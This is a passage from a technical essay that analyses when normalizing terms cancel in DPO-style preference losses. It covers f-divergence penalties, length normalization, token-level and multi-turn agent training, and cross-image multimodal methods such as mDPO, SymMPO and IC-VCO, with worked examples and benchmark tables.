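Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and undefined at t = 0. Without an inverse, a reward gap may not determine a ratio of probabilities. In the extreme case of total variation distance, f(t) = ½|t − 1| has a slope of either −½ or ½, so the implied reward gap between two responses could only be −β, 0 or β. Requiring f′ to be undefined at t = 0 keeps the optimal policy from giving any response zero probability.

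### When a response reaches zero probability

For the chi-squared divergence, f(t) = ½(t − 1)² has slope f′(t) = t − 1, which is only −1 at t = 0. A large enough reward gap can therefore make the optimal policy assign a response zero probability.

At β = 1, this does not happen in the running example. The optimal probabilities are 0.257, 0.362 and 0.380, and the implied gap between C and A is 1.386, the correct value. At β = 0.25, the equation without α would give A a negative probability. The true optimum gives A zero, B 0.267 and C 0.733. The ratios for C and A are now 3.664 and 0, so the implied gap is 0.25 × 3.664 = 0.916. This is too small by 0.470, which is α for response A. As a result, C's implied probability of beating A is 0.714 instead of 0.8.

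No other policy can fix this, because matching a gap of ln 4 at β = 0.25 would require C's ratio to exceed A's by 5.55, and C's ratio cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5. So under the chi-squared penalty, some classes of equivalent rewards have no policy that represents them, unlike in Theorem 1 of the DPO paper.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, wanted the chi-squared penalty because it grows faster for large ratios, and so does more to keep the policy near responses on which the fitted reward is reliable. To restore the cancellation, they added the two penalties together, so that f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t and

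f′(t) = t + log t.

The logarithm falls without limit as t approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability and α is zero. χPO replaces log t in the DPO loss with t + log t and clips extreme margins. Its guarantees are the same for any positive weight up to 1 on the KL part. The table compares the optimal probabilities of A, B and C under four penalties.

| Penalty | f′(t) | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
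|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log t + 1 | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 | 0.009, 0.085, 0.906 |
| Forward KL | −1/t | 0.275, 0.266, 0.460 | 0.086, 0.099, 0.814 |
| Chi-squared | t − 1 | 0.257, 0.362, 0.380 | 0, 0.267, 0.733 |
| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | t + log t | 0.379, 0.326, 0.295 | 0.087, 0.331, 0.582 |

If rewards span a range R, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) under the reverse KL, but only up to roughly 1 + R/β under χPO, which is why χPO moves less at β = 0.25. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas the number DPO needs depends on how well the data cover every policy the network could represent.

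Pipano and colleagues found that if f′ has a limit at zero, the multiplier cancels at every optimum if and only if that limit is −∞, and f does not have to be convex. Their own method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², for which f′(t) = (log t)/t. This slope rises until t = e, about 2.72, and then falls, so it has no inverse. The multiplier still cancels, so cancellation does not require f′ to be invertible. But because the slope falls after that point, once a response is more than 2.72 times as probable as under the reference, raising its probability further lowers its implied reward.

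A loss with no normalizers can still be a poor choice. When Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic-HH comparisons, alignment accuracy was 67.2% with the reverse KL and 54.3% with the forward KL. But the forward KL produced more varied text, with 21% of word pairs distinct, compared with 15% for the reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, gave 66.8% accuracy and slightly more variety than the reverse KL.

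In their experiment on Reddit summaries, Pipano and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The alternatives degraded much less under long training, but none improved much on the starting model. The group used standard DPO settings, including β = 0.01, and did not tune SquaredPO.

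### Dividing by length

A long response has more tokens over which a log-ratio can accumulate, so several methods divide by the number of tokens, |y|. Dividing the DPO identity by length gives

r(x,y)/|y| = r̂(x,y)/|y| + V(x)/|y|.

If labelers judge by reward per token, the last term cancels only between responses of equal length. Suppose A has one token and B and C have two. At DPO's optimal policy, C's reward per token exceeds A's by 0.693, but its log-ratio reward per token exceeds A's by 0.372 + 0.642 = 1.014. The second gap is larger by 0.321, which is V − V/2.

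SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, skips this identity. It simply defines the reward as (β/|y|) log π(y|x) and uses the loss

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where γ is a fixed margin. Im and colleagues, whose N-SimPO adds a penalty to this loss, describe SimPO's reward as containing a partition function that cancels. Their formula for the reward adds Z(x) to β times the length-normalized probability, without the logarithm that appears in the loss. It also defines Z(x) in terms of the same reward, and with a reference policy that SimPO does not use. Any prompt-only term would cancel here, so the cancellation is no evidence that an objective lies behind the loss.

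One candidate objective divides each response's penalty by its length, so that the policy maximizes the average of r − (β/|y|) log(π/π_ref). Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β/|y| + λ(x).

The term β/|y| depends on the response, so it does not cancel when two responses are compared. At β = 1, the length-normalized gap between C and A would be 1.886 instead of 1.386, and C's implied probability of winning would be 0.868. The error shrinks quickly as responses get longer. With β = 2 and responses of 235 and 269 tokens, the two β/|y| terms differ by about 0.001.

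A small change to the penalty removes it altogether:

β Σ_y (1/|y|) [π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − π(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)].

Each bracket is positive unless the two probabilities are equal, so this still penalizes movement away from the reference. Its derivative is (β/|y|) log(π/π_ref), so the reward equals the length-normalized log-ratio plus a constant c(x). Length-normalized DPO therefore does have a constant that depends only on the prompt, but it is not V(x), and the corresponding policy is not DPO's. In the example, c = 0.860 and the optimal probabilities are 0.212, 0.215 and 0.573. C's probability is 0.573 instead of 0.421 because a two-token response has half the penalty for the same log-ratio.

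SimPO's reward solves the same problem with π_ref replaced by a constant. That objective does not favor the starting model over any other, so initialization and the limited amount of training must be what keep a SimPO-trained model fluent.

### The token-level version

The choice of each token has its own normalizer, and *From r to Q* showed how these fit together. Let the state s_t be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let a_t be the next token. The soft value of a state is

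V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), where Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}).

Q is the reward for the token plus the value of the state it leads to. The optimal probability of each token is π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), by the same argument as for complete responses. Taking logarithms,

β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Every step contributes a difference of soft values. When the steps are added up, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so only −V(s₀) is left, and s₀ is the prompt:

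r̂(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x).

In the example, suppose that the first token selects either A or the other two responses, each with reference probability 0.5, and that a second token then selects B with probability 0.6 or C with probability 0.4. The state between the two tokens has the value ln(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4) = ln 2.8 = 1.030. For C, the first token's log-ratio is 1.030 − 0.642 = 0.388 and the second's is 1.386 − 1.030 = 0.357. They sum to 0.744, which is the log-ratio reward calculated for C earlier. A has only one token, and its log-ratio is 0 − 0.642 = −0.642. Although the two responses pass through different states and have different lengths, the prompt's value is the only state value that remains in each response's total.

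### Weights on individual tokens

DPO counts every token's log-ratio equally. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, multiply each by a weight w_t and propose the reward

β Σ_t w_t log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + β log Z(x).

The weights average 1 over a response. The main text derives the weighted loss from a penalized objective with the same weights and concludes that Z(x) cancels. The derivation exponentiates the weighted sum of log-probabilities and treats the result as a new policy. But responses still come from the original policy, so the objective is not a KL divergence between the new policy and its supposed optimum, and Gibbs' inequality does not apply. The appendices acknowledge that the solution is "near-optimal" and that finding the true optimum would take token-level dynamic programming.

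The appendix bounds the distance between the two policies rather than giving an exact solution. If δ is the largest deviation of a weight from 1, C bounds the size of any token's log-ratio, and all the policies produce responses of average length L, the total variation distance is at most 2√(δCL). Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preferred responses averaged 357 tokens and the largest share of weight on one token averaged 0.09, which makes that token's w_t about 33. The bound is informative here only if no token's log-ratio exceeds roughly 0.00002, and a policy under that limit would hardly have changed.

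The dynamic programming gives an exact answer for some weights. Suppose w_t depends only on the prompt and the tokens before position t. Each step is then an ordinary penalized choice with strength βw_t, and if the soft value of each state uses that state's strength,

βw_t log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The sum telescopes as before, and only the value of the prompt remains. Weights that depend only on position pass this test. D²PO, a 2025 method that favors early tokens, uses weights of this kind. Huang, Li and colleagues criticize such weights as rigid heuristics, although these are the weights that have an exact derivation.

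The weights in their own method, AttentionPO, fail the test because a token's weight depends on the text after it and on the other response. AttentionPO prompts the model to choose the better of the two responses, measures how much the token that gives the verdict attends to each response token, and rescales these values over the whole response. The same response can therefore have different implied rewards in two different pairs, so there may be no single reward function for the policy to optimize.

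It can still be a good way to train. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| DPO | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| SimPO | 56.79 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| AttentionPO | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| AttentionPO, length-normalized | 62.00 | 6.79 | 44.59 |

With a weaker starting model, AttentionPO scored 49.7 on Arena-Hard against DPO's 38.5, but 21.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval against DPO's 22.9. Neither SimPO nor AttentionPO follows from the objective that DPO solves, yet both often outperform DPO, so an exact derivation does not predict benchmark scores well. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that length normalization lowered scores on two of the benchmarks because it rewards the average token instead of the whole response. They also had to raise β from 0.005 to 2.0 for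 that run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length normalization.

### Text from tools and users

An agent's transcript alternates between text that the model writes and text that it receives, such as search results, program output or a user's reply. Treat each of the model's turns as one action a_k and let s_k be the whole transcript before it. The model controls a_k but not the reply, so the next state may be random, and Q has to use its average value:

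β log[π*(a_k|s_k)/π_ref(a_k|s_k)] = r(s_k,a_k) + E[V(s_{k+1}) | s_k,a_k] − V(s_k).

The step adds an expected value, but the next step subtracts the value of the state that actually occurred. Over a whole trajectory τ,

r(τ) = r̂(τ) + V(x) + Σ_k { V(s_{k+1}) − E[V(s_{k+1}) | s_k,a_k] }.

Each term in the last sum measures how much better or worse the reply was than the agent could have expected. Two trajectories from the same prompt share V(x) but not these terms. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which extends preference training to agents that solve mathematics problems over several turns, keeps the same differences between realized and expected values in the analysis of its algorithm.

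For a deterministic tool, such as a calculator, the sum is zero, and the intermediate values telescope even if the two trajectories visit different states. The code must leave the tool's text out of the log-ratios, since the model did not choose it. The problem therefore comes from randomness in the environment, such as a human user's replies or a website's changing content.

Suppose an agent can answer directly, for a reward of 0, or run a search that succeeds half the time. After searching, it reports what it found in a fixed sentence and receives a reward of ln 4 if the search succeeded and 0 if it failed. The reference policy searches half the time, and β = 1. The expected reward for searching is (ln 4)/2 ≈ 0.693, so the optimal policy searches with probability 2/3, and its log-ratio reward is 0.693 higher for searching than for answering directly.

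Suppose the agent is instead trained with ordinary DPO on whole trajectories. If the data contain only successful searches compared with direct answers, labelers prefer the search 80% of the time, and DPO raises the probability of searching to 0.8 because it attributes the tool's chance success to the agent. If successes and failures appear equally often, labelers prefer the search 65% of the time on average, and DPO ends at 0.65, close to the optimum but not at it. Comparing a successful search with a failed one has no effect, because the agent's own text has the same probability in both until the result arrives, and the fixed sentence adds nothing.

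*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) defines a normalizer over complete trajectories, Z(q) = Σ_τ π_ref(τ|q) exp(R(τ)/β), where q is the query and R(τ) is the trajectory's reward. Z depends only on the query, so it cancels. But the corresponding optimal policy multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(R(τ)/β), including the parts that the agent does not write. In the search example, Z = 1.75 and searches under this policy succeed 80% of the time, which no agent can achieve with a tool that succeeds half the time. The algebra is correct, but an agent can achieve the optimal policy only if the environment is deterministic. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* also objects that a label on a whole trajectory is coarse supervision and does not identify which step caused the success or failure.

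### Losses for multi-turn training

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that DPO is unsuited to agents because each state has its own Z(s), which cannot cancel across turns. That is too strong for deterministic environments, where the telescoping sum removes those terms. Their remedy, DMPO, changes the penalty. It compares how often the two policies visit each pair of state and action, with later turns discounted by a factor γ. They write the optimum as

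d*(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z,

where d is the discounted frequency of the pair. This Z is the same for all states. A trajectory of T turns contains one copy of β log Z per turn, so trajectories of different lengths would still have different totals. DMPO divides each discounted sum by the sum of its discounts, which leaves exactly one copy on each side. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and drop out of d/d_ref. The result is a DPO loss in which the log-ratio of turn t, counting from zero, has the weight

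φ(t,T) = γᵗ(1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T).

With γ = 0.5 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

The formula for d* is the weak point because an agent cannot choose visit frequencies freely. The environment determines how often each action leads to each state. Even with a single turn, the formula would require prompts with a high soft value to occur more often than they do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and that no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in changing environments. They describe DMPO as a good approximation.

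The DMPO paper also offers its derivation as an explanation of why length normalization works in SimPO. The parallel does not hold, because the constant enters once per turn in DMPO but only once per response in DPO. Averaging over turns equalizes the constant across trajectories, whereas dividing by length makes it unequal for responses of different lengths.

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on a simulated shop (WebShop), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories served as the preferred examples. When the rejected ones were noisy, full of repeated actions and meaningless words, the average rewards were:

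| Test set | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. With the noisy trajectories filtered out, it scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, against 0.685 for ETO, a method that collects new trajectories and trains on them with DPO. On WebShop, DMPO scored 0.701 and ETO scored 0.698.

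These gains may come from DMPO giving later turns less weight, rather than from removing a normalizer. Noisy trajectories are likely to be worst in their later turns, which fits the finding that the best γ was small with noisy data and larger with clean data. DPO's performance also fell quickly as the rejected trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's did not. Down-weighting late turns could produce both patterns whether or not the formula for d* is right.

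A different approach compares continuations from a single state. Two continuations of the same transcript share the same prompt, so V(s_k) cancels between them, and only the randomness after that point remains. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) applies this idea in an algorithm called MTPO. It estimates how each action in a state affects the chance that the final conversation wins against one from the current policy, then updates the policy separately in each state while keeping it close to the reference. The estimate averages over what happens later, so it does not credit the agent for one lucky reply. The paper proves that MTPO converges to a policy that no other policy can beat under the penalized preferences. The drawback is that MTPO returns to reinforcement learning and has to estimate a value function.

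Reinforcement learning without preference pairs has the same mismatch. Methods such as GRPO sample several trajectories from one query and subtract their average reward from the reward of each. *RTPO* (2026) points out that these trajectories have often reached different states by turn k, so the average mixes the values of those states, and subtracting it does not isolate the effect of that turn. The resulting bias can be as large as the effect being measured or larger. If all the trajectories share the same state at turn k, their average reward estimates the value of that state, and subtracting it leaves the contribution of the turn.

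## Comparing responses to different prompts or images

Some training methods deliberately compare responses to different prompts, and the prompts' soft values generally do not cancel. The main case is image-language training, where developers compare the same answer under two images, each treated as a separate prompt.

### The leftover term

Take a response y to prompt x and a response y′ to prompt x′. With the same β for both, the difference in soft values stays in the reward gap:

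r(x,y) − r(x′,y′) = r̂(x,y) − r̂(x′,y′) + β log[Z(x)/Z(x′)].

A developer who puts the two log-ratio rewards into the ordinary DPO loss sets the last term to zero.

Suppose a second prompt in the running example has the same three responses and rewards, but reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Its normalizer is Z′ = 0.1 + 0.4 + 2.8 = 3.3, and its soft value is ln 3.3 = 1.194.

| Response | Reward under both prompts | Log-ratio reward, first prompt | Log-ratio reward, second prompt |
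|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.642 | −1.194 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.051 | −0.501 |
| C | 1.386 | 0.744 | 0.192 |

Response B has the same reward under both prompts, so Bradley–Terry labelers would split evenly between the two. But the log-ratio rewards differ by ln(3.3/1.9) = 0.552, so the DPO loss assigns a 63.5% probability to B under the first prompt being preferred to B under the second. Every other comparison across these two prompts has the same error of 0.552 in the reward difference.

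The error can be much larger. If every reward on the second prompt rises by 5, the optimal policy and the log-ratio rewards stay the same. B should now win 99.3% of the time under the second prompt, but its win rate computed from the log-ratio rewards is still 36.5%.

No policy can remove the error, even in the original example. To match every reward gap across the two prompts, the log-ratio rewards would have to equal the true rewards minus one shared constant. The probabilities on the first prompt sum to 1 only if that constant is 0.642, and those on the second only if it is 1.194. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper does not help, because it allows a different shift on each prompt, which would change the reward gaps between prompts. Training on evenly split labels for B against B would therefore push B's probability away from the optimum on both prompts, down on the first and up on the second.

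### Ranking and filtering examples across prompts

A DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model, so a developer might use its log-ratio rewards to pick out the best examples in a dataset. This works when the examples are responses to the same prompt, but it can fail badly when the prompts differ.

Suppose that a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong answer has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The reference model answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time and a hard question correctly 1% of the time. The soft values are 0.999 for the easy question and 0.540 for the hard one. At the optimal policy, the log-ratio reward of the correct answer is 0.001 for the easy question and 0.460 for the hard one. A filter that keeps examples above 0.1 would discard the first answer and keep the second, although both are correct. This happens because the log-ratio reward measures how much training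 raised a response's probability, and the correct answer to the easy question already had a probability of 99%.

Gaps in implicit reward between responses to the same prompt can be compared across prompts. The correct answer scores 1 higher than the wrong one on both questions, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the prompt's soft value. A developer can therefore select pairs by the size of the gap, as long as the policy is accurate and β is the same throughout.

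Ranking single responses across prompts requires the further assumption that soft values are equal, V(x) = V(x′), for every pair of prompts compared. The best achievable trade-off between reward and penalty must be worth the same on each prompt. Log-ratio rewards satisfy this by construction because their soft value is zero on every prompt, but they measure only a response's reward minus its prompt's original soft value. People comparing answers to different questions would have to judge them by this difference, and there is no general reason to expect that they do.

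### One response under two images

Image-language models often describe things that are not in the image, an error known as hallucination. Ordinary DPO on images and text may not correct it, because the model can learn which response to prefer from the text alone. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination.

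Their remedy is a comparison that the model cannot settle from the text. It keeps the question q and the preferred response y_w fixed and changes only the image:

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|m_w,q)/π_ref(y_w|m_w,q)] − β log[π_θ(y_w|m_l,q)/π_ref(y_w|m_l,q)] ).

Here m_w is the original image and m_l is a version degraded by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original. The exact reward gap would also include β log[Z(m_w,q)/Z(m_l,q)]. Wang and colleagues omit this term without comment, which amounts to assuming that the two images have equal soft values. The full mDPO loss also includes the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor term that pushes the preferred response's log-ratio reward above zero.

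On MMHal-Bench, Bunny's hallucination rate was 56% with DPO and 42% with mDPO. Its score on questions with a false premise about the image rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6. However, its descriptions on another test, AMBER, covered 67.4% of the objects in the image with mDPO, down from 74.1% with DPO. mDPO's hallucination rate rose to 53% without the cross-image term and to 48% without the anchor, so the cross-image term, which leaves out the normalizers, contributed more than the anchor did.

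Using a random image instead of the crop as the rejected image raised the share of responses with hallucinated objects on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random images being too easy to tell apart from the original. An unrelated image may also have a very different soft value, which would make the omitted term larger, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

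### The objection to dropping the normalizers

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the two normalizers do not cancel, and they work out how the omission affects training. Let u be the difference in log-ratio rewards in the mDPO comparison, and let c = β log[Z(m_w,q)/Z(m_l,q)]. The gradients with and without the missing term are

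−σ(−(u + c)) ∇u and −σ(−u) ∇u.

Both gradients point in the same direction, so for any single pair, omitting c changes only the size of the step. Suppose B under the first prompt is labeled as preferred to B under the second. At the optimal policies, u = 0.552 and c = −0.552, so the correct weight is 0.5, but the loss uses 0.365. Liu and colleagues argue that these errors make the model attend too much to some images and too little to others.

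This makes the problem milder than the even match between B and B would suggest. In mDPO, the original image is always labeled as preferred, so the ideal margin is unbounded with or without c. Omitting c changes the relative weight of pairs in training, much as a pair-specific offset does. The omission still matters because all pairs share the same network parameters and training stops after a few passes.

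Liu and colleagues treat c as constant during training, while Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, call it policy-dependent. For a fixed reward function, c is constant because Z does not depend on the policy being trained. If a developer computes Z from the current policy's own log-ratio rewards, Z equals 1 for every image and c is zero by definition, but this only restates the assumption that the soft values are equal. To find c, a developer needs the level of the rewards under each image, which ordinary preference pairs do not contain.

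### Two responses for each image

Liu and colleagues' method, SymMPO, compares responses only under the same image. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors, to pair each image m with a similar image m′ from the dataset. Each image has its own preferred response to the same question, y for m and y′ for m′. The loss contains two ordinary DPO comparisons, one in which y is preferred to y′ under m and one in which y′ is preferred to y under m′. Each comparison has a single prompt, so its normalizer cancels. The model still has to use the image, because the correct choice reverses when the image changes.

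SymMPO has three other loss terms. One is ordinary DPO on a preferred and a hallucinated response. Another penalizes the squared difference between the margins under m and m′, on the assumption that similar images should yield similar margins. The normalizers cancel in both. The third term is an anchor on each preferred response, and its normalizer does not cancel because the anchor scores one response alone.

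The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. The last column shows SymMPO without the margin-matching term.

| Test | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO | SymMPO, no margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 40.21 | 42.78 | 44.28 | 44.46 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| MMStar, overall score | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
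| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 54.2 |
| Object-HalBench, responses with hallucinations (lower is better) | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 21.1 |

SymMPO beats mDPO in every row, but by modest margins. MMHal-Bench has only 96 images, so the difference between 42.7% and 50.0% is seven responses. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the rates were 39.6% and 43.8%, a difference of four responses.

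These gains cannot be credited to the normalizer alone. Without its margin term, SymMPO has nearly the same structure as mDPO but uses consistent comparisons in place of the cross-image one. This version beats mDPO on three tests and loses on two, including MMHal-Bench, where its hallucination rate is 4.2 points higher. Removing SymMPO's anchor raises that rate further, to 59.4%, while removing the paired comparisons raises it to 50.0%. SymMPO also learns from a second correct response that mDPO's cross-image term does not use.

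Plain DPO has a clear lead on Object-HalBench, which tests detailed image descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training data caused this. They built the responses from machine-written captions that focus on objects and the overall scene, so fine visual details may be wrong. This explanation is incomplete, because the response pairs for plain DPO came from the same captions.

SymMPO and mDPO were also trained with other kinds of contrasting image. SymMPO did better with similar, cropped, noisy and synthetic images, but mDPO did better with completely black ones. SymMPO needs a meaningful correct response for the contrasting image, and a black image has none. mDPO needs only the original response and an image that does not support it.

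### Both images in one prompt

IC-VCO, the method of Deng and colleagues, gets a shared normalizer in another way. It places both images in a single prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The response that fits that image should be preferred to the response that fits the other. A second comparison uses the instruction for the other image and reverses the preference. The model can compare the images side by side, but each DPO comparison still has one complete prompt and one normalizer. The image order is random, so the model cannot rely on position.

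In ordinary use, however, the model receives only one image. IC-VCO therefore trains on single-image comparisons too, and adds a distillation term that pulls the single-image preference probability toward the two-image one. This term applies only when the two-image probability favors the correct response and exceeds the single-image probability. IC-VCO also uses anchors and a token mask that restricts the single-image comparison to the words that describe how the images differ.

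Deng and colleagues also changed the images. Earlier methods often used a text-to-image model to create a contrasting scene, which can differ from the original in style and background. Their pipeline edits one detail of the original and makes a matching edit to the response. It produced 19,453 training samples, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 between original and edited images, compared with 72.88 for synthetic ones. They then compared the methods on five benchmarks, with these average scores:

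| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO has the highest average in every column. SymMPO and mDPO are never more than 0.18 points apart, and each beats the other in two columns. If the missing normalizers were mDPO's main weakness, SymMPO should consistently beat it. The comparison is not exact, because Deng and colleagues left out SymMPO's ordinary DPO term, which requires extra rejected responses.

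IC-VCO's lead has several possible sources. With LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and edited images, its average falls from 63.35 to 63.04 without the distillation term, to 63.10 without the token mask, and to 61.15 without the anchors. The last figure is below both mDPO and SymMPO. Those two methods also have anchors, so the anchors do not explain IC-VCO's advantage over them, but they may explain much of its advantage over plain DPO.

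Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the mismatch more directly. They trained one model with plain DPO, which compares two responses under one image, and another with a loss that compares one response under two images. The second model scored 1.97 points lower than the first with synthetic images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. The drop was smaller with edited images, as expected if similar images have similar soft values. When they introduced a mismatch into IC-VCO by comparing the same response under the two instructions, performance also fell, but by less.

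This is the best evidence that the leftover term does harm, but it does not isolate the term's effect. Comparing two responses teaches the model something different from comparing two images, and one may be more useful regardless of any normalizer. A cleaner test would train on the two-image comparison with and without an estimate of c. Deng and colleagues did not attempt this, because Z is hard to estimate.

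### Comparing instruction-response pairs

Similar comparisons are possible with text alone. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked labelers which of two responses better answered its own instruction. Labelers had a clear preference 71% of the time even when both responses had won, or both had lost, an ordinary comparison, so these judgments carry information that ordinary comparisons miss. They may be harder to make. When comparing summaries, pairs of human labelers agreed 62% of the time if the summaries were of different posts and 69% if they were of the same post. Bansal and colleagues also warn that very different instructions, such as a request for a recipe and one for help stealing a neighbor's wifi, may not allow a sensible comparison.

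Their method, joint preference optimization (JPO), replaces the probability of a response with the joint probability of the instruction and response, π(x)π(y|x). The quantity that JPO compares is therefore

β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)].

If both responses have the same prompt, the second term cancels and JPO reduces to DPO. Bansal and colleagues describe the term as a correction for the probability of the instruction and do not discuss Z.

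The correction can replace the soft value exactly if the policy also chooses the prompts. Suppose the KL penalty applies to the joint distribution of prompts and responses. By the usual argument, the optimal joint policy is π_ref(x,y) exp(r(x,y)/β) divided by a single normalizer for all prompts, which cancels even when the prompts differ. The optimal probability of a prompt is then proportional to π_ref(x)Z(x), so the second term equals V(x) minus a constant.

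If the two prompts in the running example are equally likely at first, the overall normalizer is 2.6, and the prompts' optimal probabilities are 0.365 and 0.635. The correction is −0.314 for the first prompt and 0.238 for the second. Adding these to B's log-ratio rewards of 0.051 and −0.501 gives −0.262 in both cases, so B is evenly matched across the two prompts, a result that ordinary DPO does not recover.

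The drawback is that the model must learn to produce high-value prompts more often, even though users supply the prompts. Training can also reduce the loss by changing the probability of the prompt without improving the response. This is a particular concern in summarization, where the prompt is much longer than the response.

In tests with Mistral-7B, JPO's responses beat the dataset's reference summaries 72.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for DPO. JPO was trained on about twice as many comparisons, but it still reached 71.9% with the same number as DPO, half within the same post and half across posts. It reached 71.7% using only comparisons across posts. These results suggest that the labels are useful, but the tests included no version of JPO without the correction, so they don't show whether the correction helps.

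### Weighting by prompt similarity

In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare every preferred response in a training batch with every rejected one, including those for other prompts. They write out both normalizers and acknowledge that the difference between them is meaningful, but drop it, arguing that similar prompts should have similar normalizers. A sentence-embedding model measures how close two prompts are in meaning, and the loss gives distant pairs less weight.

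Weighting reduces the influence of dissimilar prompts but does not correct the error within a pair, because the weight multiplies the whole score and shrinks the true reward gap and the leftover term together. Similar wording also does not guarantee similar soft values. Two arithmetic questions can look nearly identical even if the reference model almost always solves one and almost never solves the other, as in the earlier example with soft values of 0.999 and 0.540. The appendix also expresses the leftover term as a difference of normalizers instead of a difference of their logarithms, which would make its size 1.4 instead of 0.552 for the two prompts in the running example.

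The results depend heavily on the weights. Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the Anthropic-HH dialogues and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to those in the dataset:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same prompt only | 72.26 |
| All pairs weighted equally | 68.36 |
| 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs | 69.92 |
| Weighted by similarity, no paired data needed | 75.00 |
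| Weighted by similarity, paired data | 78.52 |

Adding cross-prompt pairs indiscriminately hurt performance, but concentrating on pairs from similar prompts raised it above what it was without any cross-prompt pairs. Differences in soft value would produce this pattern, but so would a bad answer to an unrelated question teaching the model little. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z as a limitation and suggest training a network to model how Z varies by prompt.

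### Balancing the prompts

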